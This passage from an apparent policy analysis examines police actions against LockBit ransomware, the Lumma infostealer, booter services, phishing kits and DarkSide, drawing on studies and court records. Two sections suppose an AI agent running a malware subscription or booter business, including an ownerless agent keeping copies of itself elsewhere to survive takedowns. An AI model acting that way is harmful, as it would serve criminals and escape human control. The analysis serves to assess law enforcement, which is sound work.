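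Affiliates prepared their demands by reading the data they had stolen. Some cited the cover in victims' insurance contracts, and one quoted a victim's bank balance. Some offered a discount of about 20% for payment in Monero. One victim's negotiator asked how to join the business. Such questions could have been a way to delay, although some came after the victim had paid.

Affiliates gave victims 25 Bitcoin addresses in the chats, and 19 of these received money. Castaño and colleagues found that LockBit's share, 19 to 20% of the ransom, went from 16 of them to an address in LockBit's own database, usually soon after the victim paid. Much of the rest later reached two large addresses belonging to cryptocurrency exchanges, where an affiliate could turn it into ordinary money.

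Castaño and colleagues treat the addresses in the chats as LockBit's, while Gray and colleagues and the security company Gen Digital believe they belonged to the affiliates. The second reading is more convincing, because none of the chat addresses is among the nearly 60,000 that LockBit had generated for its commissions. LockBit was therefore still letting affiliates collect the money first, even when most of them were newcomers.

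Gray and colleagues identified 118 victims, of whom 81 negotiated and 18 paid. The ransoms came to about $2.46 million and LockBit's commission to $466,143. About $2 million of the total came from one victim, whose negotiation was still open when the records stopped. Gray and colleagues found that payment by working backwards from the commission. Castaño and colleagues could match only 0.67 of the 4.96 bitcoin that LockBit's addresses received to commissions on ransoms in the chats, and the commission on the $2 million ransom accounts for most of the difference. The other 17 victims paid less than $30,000 each on average, about half the median ransom across all groups in 2025.

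### How far LockBit fell

The seized and leaked records can be compared, although LockBit may have run other panels in 2025. The monthly figures are the totals divided by the length of each period.

| | Seized records, June 2022 to February 2024 | Leaked panel, December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 194 | 75 |
| Affiliates who built attacks | 148 | 54 |
| Affiliates who negotiated | 119 | 35 |
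| Affiliates paid at least once | about 80 | 18 at most |
| Attacks built per month | about 340 | about 270 |
| Victims negotiating per month | about 100 | about 19 |

The number of attacks built each month fell by only a fifth, but the number of victims who negotiated fell by about four-fifths. Anyone with an account could make a copy of the ransomware, and some copies were probably tests. Most of the new affiliates seem to have lacked the skill or access to use a copy against a victim worth negotiating with.

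The most dramatic published comparison is less reliable. Gray and colleagues report that LockBit turned 54.1% of compromises into payments before the takeover and only 11.5% afterwards. These percentages appear to measure different things, since the first matches the share of attack-building affiliates who were ever paid (80 of 148) and the second matches the share of targeted companies that paid (18 of 156). Counted by affiliate in both periods, the share paid fell from 54% to at most 33%, and the later affiliates had only four months to get paid.

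Income fell much more steeply. The alleged $100 million in commissions averages about $2 million a month between January 2020 and the takeover. The leaked panel brought in a little over $100,000 a month, most of it from the one large ransom. Chainalysis, cited by Castaño and colleagues, estimated that LockBit's revenue had already dropped by almost 80% in 2024.

By May 2024, average monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% since the police takeover. The National Crime Agency counted 69 active affiliates, most of whom it considered less skilled than those who had left. LockBit itself may have caused part of the drop in affiliates. LockBitSupp said that he had checked every account for infiltrators and removed affiliates who had brought in no ransom payments. That rule would have left about 80 of the 194 affiliates in the seized records. He also began asking new affiliates for a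 deposit, which made it more expensive for police or researchers to join.

LockBit tried to hide the decline. Trend Micro checked 95 victims that appeared on the new leak site in the weeks after the takeover and found that more than two-thirds dated from before it. Some of the others had recently appeared on other groups' leak sites, mostly ALPHV's. The firm itself detected only one small cluster of new attacks in the first three weeks, a campaign aimed at South Korea that disguised the malware as a job application. In one chat on the new site, the ransom demand was just $2,800.

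Paul Foster of the National Crime Agency told Computer Weekly's *A landscape forever altered?* (2025) that by February 2025 British police had gone more than four months without a report of a LockBit attack in the country. In the same article, Greg Linares of the security firm Huntress said he was starting to see LockBit's new version in use and that the group was still attacking governments and hospitals. The leaked panel supports both accounts, since it shows that LockBit was finding new victims but few of them paid. The programme has survived the leak and still charges newcomers, though less than it did for the lite panel. The leaked records end too early to show what the latest version earns.

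### Reputation, servers and rivals

Trend Micro argues that Operation Cronos succeeded because it damaged LockBit's brand. LockBitSupp had new sites running within five days, so the loss of servers alone would not have stopped him for long. The firm points to Emotet and Qakbot, malware networks that returned within months after police dismantled them. Buyers of that kind of malware come back if the product works, but a ransomware operator also needs its affiliates' trust. After the takeover, one initial access broker advertised that he would not sell to anyone from LockBit.

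Trend Micro took part in the operation and so had an interest in its success, but the speed of the rebuilding and the low quality of the new affiliates support its argument. LockBit's reputation was already poor, however. Two of the most prominent criminal forums had recently banned LockBitSupp after a broker complained that he had not been paid, and Trend Micro also writes that the brand had stagnated in 2023. The broker who refused to deal with LockBit may have done so because of that complaint rather than the police operation.

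The loss of reputation is hard to separate from the operation's other effects. Police now had records of each affiliate's victims and copies of some affiliates' identity documents, so even affiliates who still trusted LockBitSupp had reason to leave. The sanctions on Khoroshev gave victims a legal reason not to pay, because an American company can face penalties for paying a sanctioned person. Foster himself credits the combination of seizures, arrests, sanctions and publicity, delivered in a planned order.

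Tim Mitchell of the security firm Secureworks told Computer Weekly that the affiliates who left LockBit had scattered to new programmes or begun working alone, and that the number of active groups had risen. Leak sites listed 61% more victims in December 2024 than a year earlier, and 80% more in January 2025. Mitchell warned that the increase could partly mean that fewer victims were paying. Foster judged that the threat had "plateaued, but not decreased" after years of growth, and he credited several police operations and better-prepared companies as well as Cronos.

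The evidence that the operation ruined LockBit is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reduced ransomware overall. LockBit had grown by taking in affiliates from disrupted rivals, and its own affiliates could leave just as easily. The affiliate who brought a victim's files from RansomHub to LockBit did so after the takeover, when LockBit's reputation was at its worst.

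## Lumma and the rented infostealers and loaders

LockBit's affiliates had to find their own way into a victim's network, and stolen passwords are one of the cheapest ways in. Lumma Stealer was an infostealer that its developer rented to criminals who collect such passwords. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of Lumma's customers by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, ranks it as the most widespread infostealer of 2024. In May 2025 Microsoft and police in several countries seized the domains it ran on, but by July it was about as active as before. It declined far more that autumn, after someone published the names of people said to run it.

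### What a subscriber rented

Lumma's main developer calls himself Shamel and is based in Russia, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer*. From 2022 he sold Lumma subscriptions on Telegram and Russian-language forums for $250, $500 or $1,000 a month, depending on the features, and offered the source code for $20,000. He marketed it with a bird logo and the slogan "making money with us is just as easy". Subscribers made their own copies of the malware and tracked the stolen data through an online portal. They also got updates, user support and a documentation site, according to the security firm Sophos.

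In November 2023 he told a researcher that he had about 400 active clients. If all of them paid monthly, they would bring in between $100,000 and $400,000 a month. He was selling the service, so he had reason to overstate the number of clients.

Some suppliers of access charged a share of the ransom instead. Rustam Gallyamov, the alleged leader of the Qakbot loader, gave ransomware groups access to infected computers in return for part of the ransom. Courthouse News reports that Qakbot's administrators received about $58 million this way between October 2021 and April 2023, or about $3 million a month. That is more than seven times the most that 400 Lumma subscriptions could bring in, but the money came from a small number of ransomware groups, and only when their victims paid.

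Lumma's customers had to infect computers themselves, and they bought other services to help. Recorded Future found them using Hector, a service that hides malware from antivirus products, and web hosts that advertise their tolerance of crime. One such host, AnonRDP, offered half-price deals to customers of Aeza, a competitor, after Aeza's chief executive was arrested in April 2025. Some Lumma customers paid for several infostealers at once, including Vidar and StealC, probably so that a takedown of one would not stop their work. Others relied on loaders. Microsoft (2025) saw DanaBot, which is also rented, installing Lumma on computers it had already infected.

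### How logs reach ransomware affiliates

Each infected computer produced a log in the customer's portal. The customer could use the log directly, as one did to commit rental fraud, or sell it through criminal forums and shops that sell stolen cards. An access broker or a ransomware affiliate could then search the logs for company logins. Some ransomware attackers used Lumma themselves instead of buying logs. Microsoft lists Octo Tempest, better known as Scattered Spider, among them.

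Only a small part of what an infostealer collects is useful for ransomware. The best published breakdown is Shadowserver Foundation's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026), which covers a competitor of Lumma. It draws on stolen data that Dutch police passed to Shadowserver, a non-profit that warns victims, and counts 29.5 million thefts from about 385,000 devices in a little under a year. Most of the email addresses belonged to the big consumer email services, and the rest were spread across many businesses, schools and government bodies. Those organisations matter most to an extortionist, because a log from an office computer may contain a password for the company's remote-access system, or a session cookie that lets the thief bypass a second login check.

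### The action of May 2025

Microsoft sued on 13 May 2025 and obtained a court order in the US state of Georgia against the domains through which infected computers contacted Lumma. Microsoft and its partners seized, suspended or blocked about 2,300 of these domains. Microsoft redirected more than 1,300 of them to its own servers, so that infected computers connected to Microsoft instead of to criminals. Europol and Japan's cybercrime centre arranged the suspension of Lumma infrastructure in their regions.

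On 19 May the US government seized two domains that hosted login pages for Lumma's customers. The next day Lumma's administrators told customers about three replacements, which the government seized the day after, according to the US Justice Department's *Justice Department Seizes Domains Behind Major Information-Stealing Malware Operation*. The administrators had to announce each new address to hundreds of customers, and investigators learned of it too.

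Microsoft found more than 394,000 Windows computers infected with Lumma between 16 March and 16 May 2025. The FBI counted thefts instead of computers, and identified at least 1.7 million occasions on which Lumma had stolen data.

Trend Micro's *Back to Business* summarises the account that Shamel, or someone posting for him, gave on a Russian-language forum on 24 May. He wrote that he had lost nearly 2,500 domains. His main server was in a country where Western police could not seize it, he wrote, so they broke in through its remote-management controller and wiped every disk twice, including the backups. He wrote that they also replaced the customers' login page with a fake that recorded visitors' IP addresses and tried to use their webcams. Neither Microsoft nor the Justice Department mentions wiped disks in its announcement. Still, a developer who wants to keep his customers has little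 reason to make up a story about police collecting their addresses.

### How Lumma came back, and what weakened it later

Cloudflare, an internet company that took part, estimated that the action had set Lumma back by days, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft raises posse to target dangerous Lumma malware*. Recorded Future found the infrastructure running again within days. Trend Micro found that the number of its customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dipped only slightly in May and returned to usual levels in June and July. The operators mostly stopped hiding their servers behind Cloudflare, moved some to Russian hosting companies and advertised less on public forums.

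In August, Recorded Future saw no sign of customers leaving. Late that month, a website called "Lumma Rats" began publishing personal details of five people it claimed ran the service, including passport numbers, bank details and passwords. On 17 September someone reportedly took over Lumma's official Telegram accounts. Trend Micro's *Shifts in the Underground* reports that the numbers of new copies of the malware and of its servers fell steadily from early September, and that customers told each other they had moved to Vidar or StealC. Amadey, a loader many criminals had used to install infostealers, also declined, apparently because it had lost so much of Lumma's business.

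Trend Micro suspects competitors were behind the exposure, and thinks the depth of the material points to an insider or hacked accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed that the five people were involved with Lumma. The exposure began shortly before the decline, which is consistent with it having contributed. The publishers also accused Lumma's team of putting profit ahead of its clients' security, and customers who had just read that police were running a fake login page may have found this easy to believe.

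Trend Micro's *Increase in Lumma Stealer Activity Coincides with Use of Adaptive Browser Fingerprinting* dates Lumma's partial recovery to the week of 20 October 2025. By then, new copies of the malware contained out-of-date server addresses, some of which Microsoft already controlled. Several Telegram channels were also posing as Lumma's, so a customer trying to renew could easily pay an impostor.

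### Operation Magnus and Operation Endgame

In October 2024, the Dutch police and the FBI led Operation Magnus against the infostealers RedLine and META. Police seized three servers in the Netherlands and two domains, compared with the 2,300 domains that Lumma lost. But they also obtained a database of the services' clients, and the United States charged Maxim Rudometov, whom it accuses of developing and running RedLine. Criminals who wanted to replace RedLine or META could already rent Lumma.

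Operation Endgame had begun that May with loaders such as IcedID, Pikabot and Smokeloader. Police have since also targeted infostealers and remote access trojans (malware that lets an attacker control a computer remotely). The table lists the main actions and the earlier one against Qakbot. "Customer data" means records of the criminals who rented the service. A dash means the announcements list nothing of that kind.

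| Action | Domains and servers | Money | People | Customer data | Activity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qakbot, August 2023 | Control of a network of 700,000 infected computers | 170 bitcoin and over $4 million in other tokens | Leader charged in 2025 | — | Leader allegedly carried on until at least January 2025 |
| Endgame, May 2024: loaders | About 2,000 domains, and servers | — | 4 arrests | Smokeloader's customer database | New variants and successor groups within a year |
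| Magnus, October 2024: RedLine, META | 3 servers, 2 domains | — | Alleged RedLine developer charged | Client database | Lumma was the most popular infostealer by May 2025 |
| Lumma, May 2025 | About 2,300 domains | — | — | Visitors' internet addresses, if the developer is right | Usual level by July, sharp fall from September |
| Endgame, May 2025: successors to the 2024 loaders | 300 servers, 650 domains | €3.5 million | 20 arrest warrants | — | DanaBot returned after about six months |
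| Endgame, November 2025: Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 servers | — | VenomRAT suspect arrested in Greece | — | Researchers expected Rhadamanthys to try again within days |
| Endgame, June 2026: SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 servers, 142 domains | €41 million flagged and restricted | — | — | StealC set up new servers |
| Endgame, November 2026: Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 servers, 257 domains | — | No arrests | — | Too early to tell |

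The figures for the Endgame rounds come mostly from the Operation Endgame website, where police publish summaries and taunt suspects in Russian. IBTimes UK's *Europol's Cyber Crackdown Disrupts 2,000 Domains* gives the count for the first round, and The Hacker News (2025) gives the expectations for Rhadamanthys. The number of domains or servers removed is a poor measure of the damage. Magnus removed the fewest but probably gave police more information about customers than the Lumma action did.

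Developers can replace a seized domain more easily than seized money. The Star's *US indicts Russian accused of ransomware attacks* (2025) reports that in May 2025 US prosecutors charged Gallyamov and asked a court to let them keep more than $24 million seized during the Qakbot investigation. They allege that he kept working with ransomware attackers for more than a year after losing his botnet, so even losing part of his savings had not stopped him.

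StealC survived differently from Lumma, whose operators ran the central servers for all their customers. A StealC customer buys an installer and sets up a control panel on his own server, so police had many separate servers to find and no single login page to seize. After the June round, Dutch police watched continuously for new ones. By November they and their partners had removed another 102, of which the Dutch took down 80, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk*. Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers* adds that some of StealC had moved to a host that ignores police complaints, and that this host went down in late October. Repeated removals may work better than a single takedown against a service with so many separate parts.

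### What a subscription leaves for police to find

Subscribers pay in advance, so the developer knows at the start of a month roughly what he can spend on servers and domains. He can also survive an interruption of a few days. With 400 customers at the $500 price, losing a full week's revenue would cost him about $46,000.

Shamel's income is steady only while customers renew. If one in five of the 400 left each month, he would need 80 new customers a month to replace them. He would have to advertise where strangers could find him, answer beginners' questions and keep a channel open for complaints. Police and researchers can read those advertisements and join those channels too.

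The seller must also know who has paid. Lumma's customers logged in with accounts, and each copy of the malware carried an identifier so that stolen data reached the right customer. Investigators can use that identifier even when they have no database. Recorded Future used it to link particular infections to one customer, and then to the name "blackowl23", which he used on several forums.

Smokeloader's operator, known as Superstar, kept a register of his customers. Police seized it in the first round of Endgame and later used it to find them. Some customers faced house searches or arrest, and others got a visit from an officer. Police have used such visits much more widely against the customers of booters.

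### If an AI agent ran the subscription

An AI agent could plausibly do much of a developer's daily work, such as releasing new versions, answering support questions and chasing renewals. It would still need an address where customers log in, a wallet, a record of who has paid and a channel for announcements. Police could seize or infiltrate each of these, as they did with Lumma. They could also subscribe and question the agent for as long as they liked.

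The agent could keep less information about its customers than human sellers have. It needs only an account number and an expiry date for each customer, whereas LockBit's leader collected identity documents from some affiliates. This would protect customers somewhat, but a careful human could do the same, and the malware would still need a way to sort stolen data by customer.

An ownerless agent has no developer to arrest, charge or sanction. How much this would protect a malware service depends on where its developer would otherwise have lived. Police arrested the VenomRAT suspect because he was in Greece. Lumma's developer, Shamel, was in Russia, and the case against Lumma produced no arrests, so he already had most of this protection. He may still have been vulnerable to exposure. The publication of five sets of passport and bank details did more lasting harm to Lumma than the loss of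 2,300 domains, and an ownerless agent has no such details to publish.

An AI agent running this kind of service would have trouble with impostors. When Lumma lost its Telegram accounts, its developer could turn to people who already knew him. An agent's customers would know it only through its accounts and keys, so anyone who got hold of these, including the police, could take over the business and its subscribers. The agent could sign its messages with a key it kept elsewhere, but that place would have to be secure.

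An ownerless agent's biggest disadvantage is that it has no one to rebuild it after police wipe its server. If Shamel's account is true, police erased his server and its backups twice, and he rebuilt the service within days because the knowledge, the contacts and presumably some of the money and code were not on the server. An ownerless agent on the same server would be gone unless it had already been paying for copies of itself elsewhere, which would add to its costs. An agent with an owner could return as quickly as Lumma did, since the owner could restart it from a copy, but police would again have someone to look for.

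## Booters and phishing kits, where police went after the buyers

Police were able to visit Smokeloader's customers because its operator had kept a register of them. They have done the same on a much larger scale with the customers of booters, websites that launch distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks for a fee. In these attacks, many machines send a site so much traffic that real visitors cannot get through. Researchers connected with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre have data on DDoS attacks going back to 2014, so the evidence on whether police can deter buyers is better for booters than for ransomware or infostealers.

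### Who buys a DDoS attack

A month's subscription to a booter service typically costs $10 to $20, according to *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019). That buys attacks strong enough to disrupt a home connection or a website without special protection, and most last five to ten minutes. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes teenagers who disrupt online exams at school and gamers who knock their opponents offline.

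Some booters also sell to people with more money. NightmareStresser, which the US Justice Department seized in September 2026, charged between €25 and €19,999, and security researchers estimated that it had more than 550,000 users (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*).

Many buyers wrongly believe they are breaking no law. Booter operators encourage this by calling their sites "stressers", tools for testing the strength of one's own servers. Buyers also take few precautions. After a round of seizures in December 2022, Vu and colleagues hosted the page shown to visitors to the seized sites and logged the visits. Only about 2% came through a public proxy or VPN that the team could detect, and none came through Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. At one cryptocurrency mixer, more than 60% of transactions came through such services. Some of the visitors to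 the seized sites were probably just curious, but that can't explain so large a gap.

The typical buyer therefore has little to gain, may not know he is committing a crime, and is easy to trace. Police also have a reason to reach him early, because many people who run booters started as customers.

### Arrests, adverts and seized domains

Police first contacted customers of LizardStresser, whose user database leaked in early 2015. That August, British police arrested six people who had bought attacks and visited about 50 others who had only registered. Registering is not an offence in Britain, so the officers could only explain the law. In December 2016, police in 13 countries arrested 34 suspected buyers and cautioned 101. Many were under 20, and some attacks cost as little as £4, according to IBTimes UK's *Global police crackdown on DDoS services nets suspected teenage cybercriminals*.

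Britain's National Crime Agency then tried to reach people before they bought anything. From December 2017 to June 2018 it paid for Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. According to Professional Security, the agency aimed the adverts at young men. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

Operation PowerOFF, an international campaign against booters, has mostly seized domains. The FBI seized 15 in December 2018, shortly before the school holidays, when attacks usually rise. It seized 49 in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023, while the National Crime Agency ran fake booters to make customers distrust the real ones. In July 2024, the National Crime Agency sent a message ending "We are watching you. Is it worth it?" to users of DigitalStress, a booter whose suspected controller had been arrested.

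By 2026, the customers had become the main target. In April, police in 21 countries made only four arrests but sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). Europol had details of over three million accounts from seized databases. The warnings amounted to less than 3% of that number, though one person can hold several accounts. Police also had more than 100 web addresses removed from search results and posted warnings on the blockchains that customers use to pay. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* describes new search adverts, bought jointly with the Dutch police, that target people in the United States and elsewhere.

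### Counting attacks before and after

Collier and colleagues measured the effects of the earlier actions with two sets of records. The first came from honeypots, machines that pose as badly configured servers. Booters often send such servers small requests with the victim's address forged as the sender, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Honeypots record the victim's address without passing on the flood. The second set came from the running attack totals that booters display on their own sites. Operators have a reason to inflate these totals, but statistical tests of the ten busiest booters showed no sign of invented numbers, and their totals fell at the same times as the honeypot counts.

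Attacks rise and fall with school holidays and were growing steadily in these years, so a simple comparison of one month with the next would mislead. The researchers fitted a model to the weekly honeypot counts from June 2016 to April 2019:

log(expected attacks) = baseline + trend + season + β × action

Here "action" is 1 in weeks affected by a police measure and 0 in all others. For the December 2018 seizures, β was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.68, there were 32% fewer attacks than the trend and season would predict. Five events had a statistically significant effect.

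| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Seizure of the Webstresser booter and arrests, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

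The longest-lasting effect came from HackForums, where booters had advertised to a large audience. The forum's owner closed the section they used after a phone call with an FBI agent, and no replacement forum came close to the size of HackForums.

Court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks fell after the vDOS and Mirai sentences, but not after the sentencing of the men behind Titaniumstresser in 2017 and LizardStresser in 2018. Punishment can also provoke buyers. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled after Dutch police led the Webstresser operation.

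The effect of arresting buyers is harder to judge. The 2015 arrests came before the period the model covers, and the December 2016 arrests fell within the 13 weeks after HackForums closed its booter section, so the model cannot separate their effect from that of the closure. Neither Collier and colleagues nor Vu and colleagues tracked whether people who received visits or warnings bought again.

The researchers looked for periods in which attacks dropped well below the model, then found that these matched known police actions and court cases. Those three years had many such events, so one or two matches could be coincidence. The differences between countries make that less likely. For example, attacks fell after the Webstresser operation in the United States and most of the European countries studied, but not significantly in Russia, which rarely extradites its citizens.

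The Google adverts had an effect for the least money. Attacks on British targets had been growing throughout 2017 but stopped growing while the adverts ran, whereas attacks on American targets grew slightly faster than before. This comparison assumes that British buyers mostly attack people in Britain, which is plausible when they are quarrelling over a game. Growth resumed after the summer, and Vu and colleagues say the effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped. Other European countries have since copied the campaign, with mixed results.

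In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of the December 2018 seizures using different data. They bought attacks on their own network to learn what booter traffic looked like, then examined five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They too found only a temporary reduction. Collier and colleagues note that this reduction was smaller than their own estimate, perhaps because five months was too short to account for seasonal changes.

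### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

Vu and colleagues studied a larger operation with more data. They used two honeypot networks, attack alerts from the security company NETSCOUT, and weekly totals from 207 booters. All four sources show a fall after the December 2022 seizures. The last column of the table gives the fall after adjusting for trend and season, calculated from the published coefficients.

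| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall | Fall in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, attack types booters mostly use | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

The fall lasted about six weeks at most. Christmas may explain part of it, because two of the four sources show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit. The May 2023 seizures had no significant effect in any of the sources.

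Visits to the booters' websites fell much further and did not recover. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually at an almost identical address. Operators gave customers extra subscription days to make up for the interruption. The new sites together drew about 5,000 visits a day, compared with 20,000 to 25,000 for the old sites before the seizures.

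Attacks returned to normal even though website visits stayed low, partly because the seizures missed two major booters that accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks. New small booters also opened, and customers can order some attacks through chat channels without visiting a website. The people who stopped visiting may never have bought many attacks. Those who stayed were harder to discourage, since the May seizures cut visits to the reopened sites by 70% but only for about two weeks.

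Some operators quit, and one who had been selling his booter's source code later advertised as a freelance programmer. All 11 booters seized in May reopened. On HackForums, Vu and colleagues found less of the old belief that booters are legal and more fear of arrest, though few posts discussed it. One customer's software kept sending a seized booter about 500 orders a day for a month and a half, apparently without anyone noticing that it was closed.

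*Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that it would be a success if booters changed from casual tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals, even if the market survived. That may be happening. *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that police action has had an effect and that attacks may be declining in number, but that huge botnets and hijacked cloud servers are making them more intense.

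### LabHost and other phishing kits

Phishing kits cost more than booters, and someone who rents a fake bank website is unlikely to think it legal. LabHost, a phishing-as-a-service business that opened in 2021, charged £200 to £300 a month. Customers could choose from more than 170 pages imitating banks, delivery companies and other organisations. A tool also let them follow a victim in real time and ask for the one-time code protecting the account. London's Metropolitan Police counted about 2,000 registered users, who had created more than 40,000 fake sites and collected 480,000 card numbers and over a million passwords.

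In April 2024, police shut LabHost down and, with partners abroad, arrested 37 people, including four they linked to running the site. They also messaged 800 users, telling each one how much he had paid LabHost, how many fake sites he had used and how many lines of stolen data he had received. Police could do this because LabHost had kept detailed records of its customers' activity. A year later, a British court sentenced Zak Coyne, who had created the site, to eight and a half years in prison.

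LabHost took in just under £1 million over its lifetime, or about £500 per registered user, enough for roughly two months at its prices. Either many users never paid or most gave up quickly, so LabHost probably had many unsuccessful beginners, as LockBit did. Such beginners may be easier to frighten off than professional fraudsters. The police figures don't show whether this is true, because they count the messages sent, not what the recipients did next.

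Since then, technology companies have led several actions against phishing kits, and they have mostly targeted sellers:

- **RaccoonO365** sold copies of Microsoft's login pages for about $355 a month through a Telegram channel with more than 850 members. In September 2025, Microsoft and Cloudflare seized 338 of its websites, and Microsoft named a Nigerian man as its leader.
- **Lighthouse** was a Chinese kit behind waves of text messages about undelivered parcels and unpaid road tolls. Google sued its unnamed operators in November 2025 and announced a day later that the service had shut down.
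- **Tycoon 2FA** passed a victim's login through to the real site and copied the session cookie. Microsoft, Europol and their partners took down 330 of its domains in March 2026.

A company can win control of a phishing kit's domains in civil court much faster than police can build a criminal case. But the company cannot arrest customers or send officers to their homes, and the booter seizures suggest that sellers soon find new domains.

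### Buyers with more at stake

A ransomware affiliate would give up far more by stopping than a booter's customer would, because he can keep tens of thousands of dollars from a median ransom, while the customer may gain only a won game. The affiliate already knows that he is committing a serious crime, so he would learn nothing from adverts that explain the law. He is also more likely to hide his identity, and British or Dutch officers could not visit him if he lives in Russia.

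The evidence from more serious services fits this. The seizures of May 2025 did not drive Lumma's customers away. Many of the affiliates who left LockBit only moved to other ransomware programmes, so a warning can make criminals change suppliers without giving up crime. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only people weakly committed to the market, but LockBit lost its more skilled affiliates because they had somewhere else to go.

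Some lessons from booters may still apply to the least successful affiliates, such as the many at LockBit who never earned anything. They have little to lose by stopping, so a message that includes their real name might be enough to make them quit. But they were extorting hardly anyone, so their quitting would do little to reduce ransomware. The closure of HackForums' booter section is more relevant to successful affiliates, because it made it harder for buyers and sellers to find each other, whether or not any one buyer was frightened.

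### If an AI agent sold the attacks

An AI agent running a booter could probably reopen a seized site within minutes, but the advantage would be small. Human operators already reopen sites in a day or two, and most of the visitors still do not come back. The agent would have to win customers again under a new address while police paid for adverts against it and search engines removed its links.

Police could still arrest or shame the customers of an ownerless agent, though not the agent itself. The agent could delete its logs, as some human operators did before reopening, but it would not control the records that internet providers and payment companies keep. Police could also use search adverts to reach people who are still looking for a seller, which does not require a customer list.

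Losing customers could also hurt such an agent more than it would hurt a person. Suppose the agent had 100 subscribers paying $20 a month and had to pay for its servers with that money. If its income fell by the same proportion as visits to the reopened booters, it would have $200 to $400 a month instead of $2,000. A human operator could live on savings or find other work until business improved.

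Buyers would be harder to deter if an agent sold only to a few experienced ransomware affiliates, who hide better and have more to gain. Phishing kits need far more customers, many of them careless. If nobody had owned LabHost, police would have had four fewer people to arrest, but they could still have used its records to send all 800 messages.

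## DarkSide and the rules criminals set after Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021 an affiliate of the ransomware operator DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which delivers about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. XSS and Exploit, the two leading Russian-language crime forums, banned advertising for ransomware that month, the first of them six days after the attack. They apparently acted on their own initiative, whereas HackForums had closed its booter section after a phone call from an FBI agent. Ransomware groups had long claimed to spare certain victims, such as hospitals. After Colonial, several of them announced stricter rules, and later cases show which rules they enforce.

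### The attack and the end of DarkSide

The group behind DarkSide used to steal payment-card data from shops and hotels. According to CrowdStrike's *DarkSide Pipeline Attack Shakes Up the Ransomware-as-a-Service Landscape*, it then used REvil, another operator's ransomware, before releasing its own in August 2020. That November it advertised for affiliates on XSS. The advert, which Arete's *Darkside Ransomware* reproduces in translation, offered them 75 to 90% of each ransom, with a higher percentage for larger ransoms. Applicants had to speak Russian, pass an interview and show proof of earlier payments.

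The rules barred affiliates from attacking hospitals, schools, public bodies, charities or anyone in the former Soviet states, and from doing anything that would damage the product's reputation. The rules did not mention pipelines or power companies.

DarkSide already knew that politics could cost it money. In November 2020, it announced a plan to store stolen data on servers in Iran, among other places. News outlets reported the Iranian connection, and four days later the group said it would avoid countries under sanctions. American law could have stopped victims from paying a group with servers in Iran.

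The affiliate attacked Colonial on 7 May 2021. The company itself halted the pipeline to contain the intrusion, and the six-day outage caused fuel shortages and price rises. Colonial paid a ransom of about 75 bitcoin, worth $4.4 million according to CyberScoop's *DOJ seizes $2.3 million in cryptocurrency payments from Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack* (2021).

On 10 May DarkSide wrote on its leak site that "our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society". Experts took the unusual statement as a sign that the scheme had gone wrong, according to Insurance Journal's *Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attackers Say They Seek Cash, Not Chaos* (2021). DarkSide also promised to check every company before an affiliate encrypted it. CrowdStrike infers that an affiliate, probably an inexperienced one who had not thought about the consequences, chose Colonial.

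Three days later DarkSide told its affiliates that it had lost its leak site and payment server. The hosting company said only that it had acted "at the request of law enforcement agencies". Someone had also moved the group's and its affiliates' money to an unknown address, according to the notice quoted by Krebs on Security (2021). DarkSide closed the programme and gave affiliates the decryption tools for victims who had not yet paid, so that the affiliates could continue the extortion on their own.

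The notice did not name the country that had seized the servers, and some observers suspected an exit scam. On 7 June the Department of Justice announced that it had recovered 63.7 of Colonial's 75 bitcoin. Investigators had followed the coins across Bitcoin's public ledger to an address for which the FBI held the private key (in effect its password). The department did not explain how the FBI had got the key. The recovered coins were then worth only about $2.3 million because the price of Bitcoin had fallen.

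According to Robinson in *US Authorities Seize the Affiliate’s Share of the DarkSide Ransom*, an analysis by the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Elliptic, the recovered coins were most of the affiliate's share. They made up 85% of the ransom, which fits the terms in DarkSide's advert. The affiliate therefore lost nearly everything he had made from the attack, but the seizure did not include the operator's commission of about 11 bitcoin.

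### What XSS and Exploit banned

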